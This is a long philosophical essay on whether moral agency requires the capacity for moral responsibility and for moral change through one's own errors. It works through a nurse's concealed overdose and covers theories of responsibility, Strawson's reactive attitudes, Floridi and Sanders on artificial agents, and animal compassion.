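# Whether moral agency requires responsibility and the capacity to be changed morally by error

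## What the question asks

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and whose acts can be morally right or wrong. Adult humans are the standard example. Hurricanes, hammers and spiders are not moral agents, and philosophers disagree about young children, psychopaths, corporations, some animals and, more recently, AI systems. They disagree partly about what a being needs to qualify. One proposed requirement is that a moral agent must be able to be morally responsible for what it does. Another is that its own wrongdoing must be able to change it morally, as guilt over a betrayal can make a person more loyal. Most adults seem to meet both requirements, so it is hard to tell from ordinary cases whether either is essential.

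Suppose a nurse, hurrying at the end of a long shift, misreads a chart and injects a man with ten times the prescribed dose of a sedative. She notices a few minutes later, but he seems to be breathing normally, so she writes the prescribed dose in the record and tells nobody. Now suppose an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, also delivers ten times the right dose to someone because its sensor is worn, while its display shows the correct figure. The two cases look fairly similar from the outside, since each involves an overdose and a false record of it. But the nurse did something wrong, while the pump only malfunctioned.

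People blame pumps as well as nurses, in a way, so blame alone doesn't explain the difference between them. In *Minimalist Blame*, Fricker (2025) discusses the habit of blaming faulty brakes for a car crash, and she finds it implausible that none of this talk involves real blame. For her, the best kind of blame between people also aims to bring the wrongdoer to a remorseful understanding of what she did, which nobody hopes for from a pump. The explanation therefore has to start from what the nurse can do and the pump cannot, and it is difficult to say which of her abilities matter.

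### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

The pump is not a moral agent because it is not an agent at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, very generally, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. "Act" has looser and stricter senses. The pump acts only in the loose sense in which a fire acts when it burns a log, while a cat stalking a bird acts in a stricter sense. A long tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* traces to Plato and Aristotle, distinguishes both kinds of activity from what human beings do intentionally.

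The nurse acts in the strictest sense, although she never intended an overdose. On the standard conception of action, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. The nurse meant to give an injection, and the injection was an overdose, so the overdose is something she did by mistake. Nothing that happens in the pump is intentional under any description. The false entry in the record is a simpler case, because the nurse meant it to be false in order to stay out of trouble.

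The cat is an agent but not a moral agent. A moral agent can also take moral considerations as reasons. The nurse could see that the man might stop breathing, that a doctor ought to know, and that this counted against keeping quiet, but she kept quiet anyway. Someone who can act for moral reasons can still ignore them, and much wrongdoing consists of doing so.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn is a moral patient but not a moral agent. The nurse is both, because she wronged the man she injected, and the hospital would wrong her if it also blamed her for the pump's overdose. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, calls moral patients "moral recipients" and doubts that anything could be a moral agent without also being one, except in a weak sense of agency that includes robots and corporations. Semler (2025), in the doctoral thesis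 *On Artificial Moral Agency*, finds no obvious reason to rule out a moral agent that is not a moral patient, and leaves the possibility open.

### Different meanings of "moral agency"

Philosophers use the term "moral agency" in ways that may not refer to the same thing. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, compares three of them. For Vinit Haksar, moral agents are those we expect to meet the demands of morality. They are accountable, have moral duties, and are open to praise and blame. For Gary Watson, moral agents can "act effectively and competently in moral matters", govern themselves, and answer to others. Nomy Arpaly does not define moral agency, but she has a theory of what makes a person praiseworthy or blameworthy for a particular act, which she calls moral worth. Readers who want a definition have to infer it from the abilities that the theory presupposes.

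Semler complains that Haksar leaves it unclear whether a moral agent needs all of the features he describes or only some, and that Watson does not settle whether self-government and accountability are part of moral agency or merely help a person to act competently. The complaint about Haksar is fair, though he is a little more definite than it suggests. He writes that moral agents are subject to duties and "therefore" to praise and blame, so he thinks that being subject to praise and blame follows from having duties. Much of the dispute is about whether it does.

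All three accounts include the nurse, but they disagree about other cases, such as a two-year-old who bites his brother. Semler holds that toddlers are agents but not moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. Nailer's thesis *Moral Agency* (2022), which builds on Arpaly's work, tentatively dates the most basic kind of moral agency to about 18 months. Nailer reports that Arpaly herself puts it later, around the time a child can correctly say "it's not fair". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collectives and moral agency* (1998) suggests that the parties to such disputes may simply be applying different standards. For example, adults tell a child of two that it ought not to kill, and may even punish it if that does some good, but they do not think it would be fair for the child to suffer in hell.

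If "moral agent" just means "being that is accountable for its conduct", then every moral agent can be responsible by definition, and no example could show otherwise. Semler's two works of 2025 define the term differently. In the article, a moral agent is, roughly, something that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible. In the thesis, one type of moral agent is not accountable for what it does, so it cannot be blameworthy. She is entitled to both usages, but someone who consulted each work on whether a moral agent must be capable of deserving blame could easily reach opposite answers. Defining a moral agent as a being that can act for moral reasons, and whose acts can be right or wrong, leaves open whether moral agency requires responsibility.

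### The two conditions

With that definition in place, the two requirements are these:

- The responsibility condition: nothing is a moral agent unless it is capable of being morally responsible.
- The change condition: nothing is a moral agent unless its own moral errors can change it morally.

Calling the nurse responsible for an act may mean that the act expresses her character, that she owes a justification for it, or that it is proper to blame her for it. How strong the responsibility condition is depends on which of these it requires.

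The change condition requires that error be able to change the agent morally. The pump's error may well lead a technician to find the fault and replace the sensor, which makes the next patient safer but doesn't change the pump morally. People can also behave better without changing morally. Nailer distinguishes better behaviour from better character, using the example of a child who learns to share toys purely out of obedience, without coming to care about anyone's feelings. Similarly, if the nurse checks every dose twice from now on only because she fears audits, her patients benefit, but so far she has become a more cautious employee, not a more honest or caring one.

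Both conditions concern capacities, which a being can have without using. The nurse is still a moral agent when she is asleep. If the pharmacy had mislabelled the vial, she might not be responsible for the overdose, but she would still be capable of being responsible for things. So an excuse on one occasion is not evidence against the responsibility condition. Likewise, if she feels nothing about the concealment and does it again next month, she has failed to change, but that does not show that she could not. Semler makes the same distinction about consciousness. She separates the question of whether a being must be conscious to have moral agency from the question of whether consciousness must play a part each time the being exercises it.

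Showing that something is a usual sign of moral agency, or a usual route to it, also doesn't show that it is necessary. Semler warns against "conflating the common case with necessity", and this warning is especially relevant to moral error. Remorse is one of the most common signs that a person has grasped what she did, and learning from past mistakes is one of the most common ways people become conscientious, but neither fact establishes the change condition. Imagine two equally honest nurses. One learned honesty from a lie that went badly, and the other had good teachers and never told a serious lie. If both are moral agents, a history of error can lead to moral agency but isn't required for it. The change condition is consistent with this example, since it requires only that an error could still change the second nurse if she made one. But anyone who defends the condition has to show why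 that capacity matters, and can't do so just by describing how most people grew up.

### Four positions

The two conditions are separate claims, so a philosopher may accept both, reject both, or accept either one alone.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, comes close to accepting both conditions. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that a being can be ethical only if it makes sense to suppose that it might feel remorse, which requires a life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness transform. He adds in a footnote that he could make the same claim by saying that machines cannot be held responsible for moral decisions. He therefore treats the two conditions as nearly the same, although feeling remorse is not quite the same as being changed by error, because a person can feel remorse and stay much as they were.

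The Kantian view links the conditions by a different argument. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The inner life and the Kantian view* (1998) presents it, a person has a self distinct from her character, the self has some power to change that character after reflection, and she is accountable only to the extent that she has this power. If that is right, and if every moral agent must be capable of accountability, then every moral agent must be capable of changing its character. This is not quite the change condition, since a Kantian self might reform itself by an effort of will without first doing anything wrong.

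A philosopher who accepts only the responsibility condition thinks that a moral agent must be open to praise and blame but need not be able to learn from its wrongs. Nailer defends roughly this view of what he calls basic moral agents. He argues that praise and blame are appropriate for these agents simply because they act out of good or ill will, which he thinks requires desires about other beings' mental states. They need no control over their own moral development. Nailer reserves the ability to justify oneself and improve one's character for a more demanding kind of agency, which he calls "flexible" moral agency. His case depends on using "blame" to mean only the judgement that an agent is bad, without resentment or punishment.

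Defenders of the change condition alone are harder to find. The nearest published view may be that of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who in 2004 proposed three marks of moral agency: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Their list includes the ability to change but, in Semler's summary, not responsibility. But adaptability is a much looser requirement than being changed morally by a wrong, and computer systems can meet it. A sceptic about free will would be a more natural defender. Nailer points out that such sceptics need not deny that moral agents exist. One of them could hold that nobody is ever truly responsible, but that people still do right and wrong, and that they differ from cats because they can recognise their own wrongs and become better for it.

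Rejecting both conditions means thinking that a being could do wrong while being neither responsible nor capable of moral improvement. Semler's thesis comes close to this position. It describes "deontic" moral agents, whose acts can be right or wrong although the agents are not accountable for them. They need only be able to act intentionally and have some moral concepts. Her examples include children and, on one plausible description of their abilities, psychopaths. She argues that teaching these agents cannot be the only reason people call their acts wrong, since people still do so when they know the teaching will not work. But she denies only that these agents are accountable, and allows that weaker forms of responsibility might apply to them. Teaching that never makes someone accountable might also still change him somewhat.

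### What would refute each condition

One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim of the form "nothing is a moral agent unless...". A counterexample to the responsibility condition would be a being that acts for moral reasons and does right and wrong, but could not be responsible for any of it. A counterexample to the change condition would be a being that does right and wrong, but could not be changed morally by any error of its own. Either case could be imaginary, as long as it is coherent, because both conditions are claims about what moral agency is. The nurse has both capacities, so her case cannot show whether a moral agent could lack one of them.

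The hard part is showing that the candidate is a moral agent without relying on the condition being tested. A man might be cruel, know it, and be incapable of ever regretting it. Someone who says he can't be a moral agent because he can't learn from what he does assumes the change condition without defending it, and a critic who merely insists that he is one assumes the opposite. The critic would do better to give an independent reason, for example that the man understood his victim's pain as a reason to stop and was able to act on it. A defender of the condition may then grant that the man is a moral agent but argue that he has the capacity to change morally and has never used it.

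### Phenomenal consciousness

Some of the disputed cases also depend on phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Sentience often means the narrower capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being has access consciousness when the information in its mental states is available for reasoning, memory and the control of action. Philosophers separate phenomenal from access consciousness by imagining a "zombie", a being that functions exactly as a human being does but feels nothing. A zombie nurse would register the overdose, falsify the record, perhaps confess a week later and check her doses more carefully afterwards. Semler argues that such a being could be a moral agent, whereas an inner life is essential on the Kantian view in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.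 Philosophers usually describe remorse as painful, so if only remorse can turn an error into moral change, the zombie's confession and new carefulness would not satisfy the change condition.

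## What responsibility is, and why a moral agent might need it

The responsibility condition concerns only one of several senses of "responsible". The worn sensor is responsible for the pump's overdose in the sense that it caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the similar example of a cat that is to blame for knocking over a vase, and notes that almost all philosophers who discuss blame set this causal sense aside. A person can also cause harm without being morally responsible for it, as in the example from the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect.

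"Responsible" can also mean having a duty, as the nurse is responsible for the patients on her ward before anything has gone wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prospective responsibility, as distinct from retrospective responsibility for what a person has already done. Legal liability is different from both. A court might order the hospital to pay for the pump's overdose although nobody who worked there did anything wrong, and someone who lies to a friend about why she missed his party may be morally responsible for the lie without breaking any law.

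If a person is morally responsible for an act, her relation to it makes certain responses to her appropriate. Philosophers disagree about which responses matter, so they distinguish three senses of moral responsibility.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

In 1990 Susan Wolf criticised "real self" theories, which base people's responsibility for what they do on their own values. She objected that a person's values might come from a traumatic childhood, and that tracing an act to those values would then be only a superficial way of holding the person responsible. Gary Watson replied in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that this kind of responsibility, which he called attributability, is not superficial, because an act that comes from someone's values shows what she stands for. But he agreed with Wolf that people also go beyond judging each other's characters, making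 demands on one another and responding harshly to those who fail to meet them. He called openness to this treatment accountability. Levy's summary, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, is that someone is accountable for an act if it is fair to impose sanctions on her for it.

David Shoemaker added answerability in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and developed all three senses in a 2015 book. Talbert reviews the book in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2016) and reports that Shoemaker ties each sense to something people care about in one another. Attributability concerns a person's character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns her judgement about reasons, which others may approve or criticise. Accountability concerns her regard for other people, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger.

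The nurse's false entry in the record is attributable to her if it reflects what she cares about, for example if she values her job more than her patient's safety. If she is normally scrupulous and wrote it in a panic, it may reveal little about her character. She is answerable for it because the ward doctor can ask why she wrote the prescribed dose instead of the real one. Shoemaker thinks this contrast is essential, so an answerable person must be able to see the reasons for the option she rejected, as the nurse could. She is accountable if the patient may fairly resent her and the hospital may fairly discipline her. For Shoemaker, that also requires her to be capable of empathy, because the angry patient is demanding that she appreciate what she did to him from his point of view.

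The overdose itself is harder. If the doctor asks why she injected ten times the dose, she can explain how it happened, but she can't give reasons in its defence, because she never decided to do it. She may still be answerable for it, since carelessness can reflect a person's priorities. Perhaps she would have checked the chart twice if she had thought the man's safety mattered more than getting home. If the slip reflected nothing about her, most philosophers would say that nobody can blame her for it. Reis-Dennis (2017) disagrees in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, arguing that even anger and resentment can be justified when an act discloses nothing significant about the agent's values or will.

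In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She rejects attributability as a separate category, pointing out that people withdraw judgements of character when they learn that someone isn't answerable. For example, a man who never visits his injured friend in hospital may seem a coward until people learn that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder.

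Smith argues against a separate category of accountability using two of Shoemaker's own examples. In one, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she dislikes them and has dropped many hints, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, Martha discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker holds that George is answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs. Smith asks us to imagine that Martha finally loses her temper about the carnations. George and his conduct have not changed, so it would be strange if he had become responsible in a new sense. Smith concludes that cheating is simply a more serious failure than thoughtlessness.

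This shows that Martha's reaction can't determine which kind of responsibility George has, but the kinds could still require different abilities, and that question matters most for the responsibility condition. Shoemaker suggests that some autistic people can weigh reasons well but are impaired in empathy, so they are answerable but not accountable. He also suggests that some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are accountable but not answerable, because they can respond to the demand to feel what they have done, even though criticising their judgement may be unfitting. If he is right about even one of these groups, "capable of being morally responsible" is ambiguous, and a being might satisfy the responsibility condition in one sense and fail it in another.

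### Control and knowledge

On most accounts, a person is responsible for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was doing. The nurse would have lacked control if someone had seized her hand and pressed the plunger, and she would have lacked knowledge if the pharmacy had mislabelled the vial.

Ignorance doesn't always excuse, however. The nurse didn't know the dose was wrong, but only because she had misread the chart. On a common view, ignorance fails to excuse when it is the person's own fault, as when she has skipped a check that would have revealed the error. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that all blame for unwitting wrongs must trace back to something the person did while knowing it was wrong. On their view, if the nurse never knowingly cut a corner, she is blameworthy only for hiding the overdose, not for the overdose itself.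 The same reasoning would excuse many other people, including a slaveholder who sincerely thought slavery permissible and had never knowingly ignored evidence against it. Some philosophers accept this result, while others take it as a sign that the requirement is too strict.

These disputes are about particular acts, but the control and knowledge conditions also matter for moral agency in general. A being that could never control what it did, or never understand what it was doing, could not be responsible for anything.

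### Fischer and Ravizza on reasons-responsiveness

In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue for a kind of control that doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. We naturally think of control as including that ability, which creates a problem if determinism is true, because the past and the laws of nature would then make every act inevitable.

Fischer and Ravizza begin from a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In a version about the nurse, a colleague wants the overdose hidden and has secretly gained the power to interfere with her thinking. If she showed any sign of recording the true dose, he would make her write the false one. She shows no such sign, so he does nothing. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible, because she wrote the false dose for her own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza conclude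 that responsibility requires only "guidance control", which she has if she guides her behaviour in the right way, whether or not she could have done something else. Critics reply that the colleague needs some way of knowing what she will do. If her choice is determined, those who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that she is responsible. If it isn't, she may have had an alternative.

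Fischer and Ravizza argue that guiding one's behaviour in the right way requires responding to reasons. But with the colleague standing by, the nurse would have made the false entry whatever reasons she had to be honest, so she herself doesn't respond to reasons in this case. They therefore examine the mechanism that actually produced the act, which was her ordinary deliberation. They keep that mechanism the same, leave out the colleague's interference, and ask what she would have done if she had faced different reasons.

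Fischer and Ravizza also have to say how responsive the mechanism must be. If it had to respond to every sufficient reason, nobody who acted against a good reason, as the nurse did, would be responsible. If responding to one bizarre reason were enough, some deeply disturbed people would count as responsible. They separate receptivity, which is recognising reasons, from reactivity, which is acting on them. They require an understandable pattern of receptivity that includes some moral reasons. They require much less reactivity, because they believe a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

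The nurse passes this test. Suppose she would have recorded the true dose if the man had turned blue, or if she had known a colleague was about to give him a second injection. Suppose also that she would have seen a stopped heart as a still stronger reason. These responses form a coherent pattern, and some of them concern the man's welfare. Someone who thought she ought to report a tenfold overdose but saw no reason to report a twentyfold one, which she knew was more dangerous, would lack such a pattern.

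Suppose a second nurse makes the same false entry because a hypnotist has planted the suggestion that she must always record the prescribed dose. She would write it even if only the true figure could save the man's life. The mechanism behind her entry doesn't respond to reasons, so she fails the test and isn't responsible for the entry, although she may well be responsible for what she does during the rest of her shift.

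The mechanism must also be the agent's own. If neuroscientists replaced someone's way of deliberating overnight, the new mechanism might respond well to reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza would not hold her responsible for its results until she had in some sense taken responsibility for it.

Their weak requirement on reactivity is open to doubt. A man with a severe phobia of blood might be unable to bandage a bleeding stranger, yet able to do it if his own child were dying. It doesn't follow that he could have helped the stranger. But the general idea that responsible people can recognise reasons and act on them has survived this kind of objection, and several later philosophers have applied it to whole agents instead of mechanisms.

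### Strawson on excuses and exemptions

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963) begins with how people respond to each other rather than with the abilities of the person they are judging. Strawson points out that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I won't resent the accident. He calls such responses reactive attitudes. Resentment and gratitude are responses to how others treat us, indignation is a response to how they treat someone else, and guilt and remorse are directed at oneself. Strawson thinks that all of them rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

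Strawson then considers what makes resentment subside. Some pleas, such as "he didn't mean to" or "he was pushed", show that the injury was compatible with goodwill. They give us a reason not to resent this injury, but we could still resent the person for others. A second group of pleas, such as "he's only a child", gives us a reason to see the person himself differently. We tend to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards such a person, and think in terms of managing, treating or training him. We may still fear, pity or even love him, but if our attitude is wholly objective, we can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him. Watson later called the first kind of plea an excuse and the second an exemption.

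The mislabelled vial would excuse the nurse. A two-year-old who wandered onto the ward and pressed the buttons on the pump would be exempt. Strawson also mentions a plea that fits these categories less neatly, that someone "has been under very great strain recently". The nurse could make this plea too, because she was at the end of a long shift. He thinks it reduces our resentment because we normally deal with people under normal stresses, not because it shows that the person is incapable of ordinary relationships.

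A permanent exemption, unlike an excuse, would mean that someone lacks the capacity for responsibility. In Strawson's terms, the responsibility condition therefore implies that nobody who is permanently exempt is a moral agent. But his distinction between excuses and exemptions doesn't itself imply this. To exempt someone is to say that he isn't an appropriate target of the demand for goodwill, and showing that he can't do wrong requires a further argument.

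It also matters why he isn't an appropriate target. On one reading of Strawson, people are responsible because a community treats them as responsible, not the other way round. Fischer and Ravizza object that this would put a community's practices beyond criticism. On this reading, a society that regarded its servants merely as creatures to be managed would not be mistaken about whether they were responsible. R. Jay Wallace defends a more moderate version, agreeing that facts about responsibility depend on our practices but holding that those practices can be judged by a standard of fairness. He thinks it is reasonable to hold someone accountable only if that person could take part in an exchange of criticism and justification. Watson similarly argues that a moral demand makes sense only if the other person can understand it. On both views, people are exempt because of something they can't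 do.

### The argument for the responsibility condition

Those proposals suggest an argument that every moral agent must be capable of responsibility:

1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons.
2. If a being can act for moral reasons, others can properly ask it to justify what it does.
3. A being that others can properly ask to justify what it does is capable of being morally responsible.

If all three premises are true, then so is the responsibility condition.

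The first premise follows from the definition of a moral agent, but how strong it is depends on what counts as acting for a moral reason. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, contrasts helping people out of concern for them with helping them because they are annoying and you want them to stop asking. Only the first helper acts for a moral reason. This seems right, but it leaves open how well the helper must understand her reason.

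That matters a great deal for the second premise. The argument for it is that anyone who acts for a reason takes something to count in favour of the act, and so has something to defend. Smith's example of a question that doesn't demand a defence is "Why are you so short?", which could at most be a request for an explanation. Asking the nurse why she falsified the record does demand a defence, because she did it to stay out of trouble, and she can be wrong about whether that was a good enough reason.

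But Gudmunsen also imagines a person who can't speak and who acts entirely from sympathy or from refined but unreflective imitation of others. This person responds successfully to moral reasons, but may lack the concepts to understand them. Asking this person for a justification seems pointless, which would make the second premise false.

Smith can partly answer this, because she says only that a responsible person is open "in principle" to demands for justification. There may be nobody in a position to make the demand, and the person need not have thought about her reasons at the time or remember them afterwards. So a man who can't speak could still be answerable, like a nurse whose colleagues never find out what she did. But Smith also says it must be reasonable to expect the person to defend her reasons, and it isn't if she can't grasp them at all. Nailer's 18-month-old moral agents raise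 the same problem. A toddler who comforts his crying sister may be acting out of concern for her, but nobody could reasonably expect him to defend his reasons.

A defender of the argument could reply that to really act for moral reasons, an agent must also recognise the reason as a reason and be able to compare it with reasons for doing something else. This makes the second premise very plausible, but the first now excludes the toddler and the sympathetic imitator from moral agency. Someone who includes them when defending the first premise but forgets them when defending the second has used "act for moral reasons" in two senses. The argument works only for agents who understand their reasons well enough to defend them, and people who deny the responsibility condition will dispute that these are the only moral agents.

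The third premise is true by definition for Smith, who thinks that being morally responsible for something just means being open in principle to demands for its justification. Shoemaker would accept it for one of his three senses of responsibility. Those who tie responsibility to deserved blame may reject it. Rosen, for instance, holds that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, and one can ask the nurse to explain herself without thinking that.

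The argument therefore shows, at most, that moral agents must be capable of answerability. It probably supports some capacity for attributability as well, because a being that regularly acts on reasons it understands will usually reveal something of what it values. To establish accountability, it would need a fourth premise, that whoever can properly be asked to justify a wrong, and has no good justification, can fairly be blamed or punished for it. Smith accepts something close to this for moral criticism, including resentment and reproach, although she allows that legal punishment may have separate conditions. Watson thinks that fairness may demand more. His example is a person whose "squalid circumstances" made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop respect for moral standards. We can ask such a person why he did what he did and still doubt that it would be fair to treat him as harshly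 as someone who had every advantage.

Watson's example shows that accountability can be reduced, but not that it can be absent. Scepticism about free will gives a better reason to doubt the fourth premise. Galen Strawson argues that people act as they do because of how they are, and that to be ultimately responsible for their acts they would have to have created themselves, which is impossible. Derk Pereboom also denies that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, meaning simply for having acted wrongly. If either is right, and moral agents must be capable of deserving blame in that sense, then there are no moral agents. Gudmunsen thinks that a theory on which most adult humans aren't moral agents is no longer about moral agency, which seems fair. Sceptics therefore have good reason to reject the responsibility condition if it requires basic desert. They can still accept it if it requires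 only answerability, since people could go on asking one another for justifications even if nobody deserved to suffer. Rudy-Hiller argues in *It's (almost) all about desert* that the most basic disagreement in the study of responsibility is about the role of deserved harm, and that disagreement makes a large difference here.

### Is the condition true by definition?

Some philosophers would say that moral agency requires responsibility by definition, so no argument is needed. Carissa Véliz, whom Gudmunsen quotes, writes that being a moral agent "just means that one is responsible for one's moral actions". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a person chained to a rock may have no opportunity to be responsible for anything and still be a moral agent. Gudmunsen suggests reading such definitions to mean that a moral agent has the capacity to be responsible for a sufficiently wide range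 of actions. On that reading, the responsibility condition is trivially true.

Christian List defines a moral agent differently, as an agent that can make judgements about right and wrong and respond appropriately to them. He says responsibility also requires being well informed and in control of one's actions. So a being that could never meet those further requirements might be a moral agent on his definition without being capable of responsibility. Gudmunsen replies that an agent that fits List's definition can know things, and can probably control its actions too, particularly if control is a kind of reasons-responsiveness. This argument is substantive because it starts from a definition that doesn't mention responsibility and tries to show that responsibility comes with the abilities the definition does mention.

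Gudmunsen has two other reasons for including responsibility in the definition: most people intuitively link it to moral agency, and a theory that separated the two would be harder to use, because we treat agents largely according to whether they can be responsible. Neither reason is decisive. Gudmunsen notes that good theories sometimes overrule ordinary classifications, as when botanists count tomatoes as fruit. In the end, Gudmunsen stipulates the responsibility requirement for the purposes of the thesis.

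If the definition of a moral agent mentions only moral reasons and right and wrong, the responsibility condition is a substantive claim. Even so, the first of the three premises in its favour gets much of its support from the definition of a moral agent, and the third, at least for Smith, from the definition of responsibility. Only the second connects acting for moral reasons with being open to other people's demands, so the dispute is mostly about that connection. One way to settle it would be to find a being that acts for moral reasons but could never be expected to justify itself, and then ask whether its actions can be wrong or merely harmful.

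## Moral agents that are not responsible

Three well-known views conflict, or seem to conflict, with the claim that a moral agent must be capable of responsibility. The first is that some software counts as a moral agent, the second is that some animals act for moral reasons, and the third is that nobody ever deserves blame.

### Software as a source of good and evil

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it. A level of abstraction is the set of features, or observables, that an observer takes into account. A car's owner may consider its alarm and where she parks it, a mechanic its engine, and an economist its resale value. All three describe the same car correctly, but the mechanic's description is the most useful for finding out whether it will start.

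At a given level, something is an agent if it has three properties. It is interactive if it and its surroundings act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without an outside stimulus. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie designed in the early 1960s using matchboxes and beads. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, and the colours of the beads inside stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator takes out the beads for the losing moves. After a tied game, the operator adds another bead of the same colour to each box used, and after a win, three. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

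Someone who watches a single game can see that Menace responds to its opponent and that its moves aren't fixed in advance, but can't see it adapt. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level Menace is an agent. Someone who can also see inside the boxes sees that Menace always follows one fixed procedure and that the games only change the number of beads. At that level Menace doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders think the tournament is the better model for most modern software, because users can see what it does but not its code.

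An agent is a *moral* agent, on their account, if it can cause moral good or evil. Suppose the hospital replaces its worn pump with one that monitors each patient's breathing and revises its own dosing rules according to how earlier patients responded. To a doctor who sees the doses and the patients but not the code, the new pump is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Because it can also kill people, it would be a moral agent. It would be a good one if its errors stayed below a threshold people had set, just as an email filter is good if it misplaces no more than a certain percentage of messages.

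Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to blame such a device, but they distinguish identifying the source of an evil from judging whether that source is responsible. Confusingly, they call the source "accountable", meaning only that the evil came from it. We can still act against a source that isn't responsible, without punishing it, by monitoring and modifying the program, disconnecting it from the network, or deleting it without a backup. Antivirus software already does roughly this with infected files.

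The river is an awkward comparison because it shows that we can correct a source of harm that isn't an agent. The human examples are more persuasive, but they don't refute the responsibility condition either. Oedipus wasn't responsible for killing his father, because he didn't know the man was his father, but he was capable of being responsible for things. Parents tell small children that they have behaved badly before the children are responsible for much. But a small child, unlike the pump, may have some concern for those he hurts.

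Many critics object that this account changes the subject. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions for action on the traditional view: the agent has a mental state that includes an intention to act, it behaves outwardly, the mental state causes the behavior, the behavior has an effect, and the effect is on someone who can be helped or harmed. She thinks computers can satisfy all of these except the first. She also argues that some levels of abstraction are wrong for discussing moral agency because they leave out the people who designed and used the machine. If a child steps on a landmine years after a war, the mine explodes without anyone's help, but it explodes because some people designed it to and others buried it there. For Johnson, the same is true of a program that learns to break into computers in ways its designer couldn't have predicted. She says such things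 are "moral entities", which matter morally because of what people built them to do, but they aren't moral agents.

Johnson's point about levels of abstraction seems right, since a description that omits the soldiers can't show that the mine acted alone. Her argument about intentions is weaker. She traces intentions to a human freedom she admits is mysterious, and says we can't know whether computers have anything like it. She then concludes that they never could, which doesn't follow.

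Other critics object to the definition itself. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, accept the three criteria only for basic agency, which they think even bacteria have. If bacteria do meet the criteria, and an epidemic is an evil, the bacterium that causes cholera might be a moral agent. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly compares removing harmful programs to swatting flies, and says there is little value in calling the flies moral agents.

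Floridi and Sanders can reply that their definition is useful because it lets us investigate a harm without insisting that a human is guilty of it. But Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, offers a way to do this without redefining moral agency. He calls anything that helps to bring about a moral outcome a "moral factor", which covers pumps, speed bumps and people, and he keeps "moral agent" for beings that can deliberate about right and wrong and be responsible. Brey thinks a definition that covers both speed bumps and drivers obscures the difference between redesigning a thing and arguing with a person.

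Brey includes responsibility in his definition of moral agency, so he can't use that definition to show that moral agency requires responsibility. But the pump also fails a more neutral test, because it doesn't act for moral reasons. A better counterexample to the requirement would be a being that cares about others but couldn't be responsible.

### Animals that act from compassion

Rowlands (2012) thinks an elephant might be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does. *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, a Spanish summary of his book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, describes Eleanor, a dying elephant who could no longer stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, lifted her to her feet and gently pushed her to make her walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace cried out, tried once more to lift her, and stayed with her for an hour as it got dark. Rowlands doesn't claim to know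 what motivated Grace, but he argues that it could have been compassion and that nothing in the concept of a moral motive rules this out.

His argument depends on what he calls morally laden emotions. Suppose a man is indignant because a colleague snubbed him. His indignation is mistaken if she didn't snub him, and misplaced if she did but he deserved it. It is neither mistaken nor misplaced only if she treated him badly, whether or not he ever has that thought. Similarly, Grace's compassion might be appropriate only if Eleanor's suffering is bad, but it can respond to that moral reason even if Grace is unable to think "this suffering is bad".

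Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard disagree. They argue that a moral motive is one that we ought to act on or resist, and that we can't be obliged to resist a motive unless we are able to. Resisting a motive requires control over it, which requires stepping back and asking whether it is good. Grace presumably can't do that, so on this view her concern for Eleanor only resembles a moral motive.

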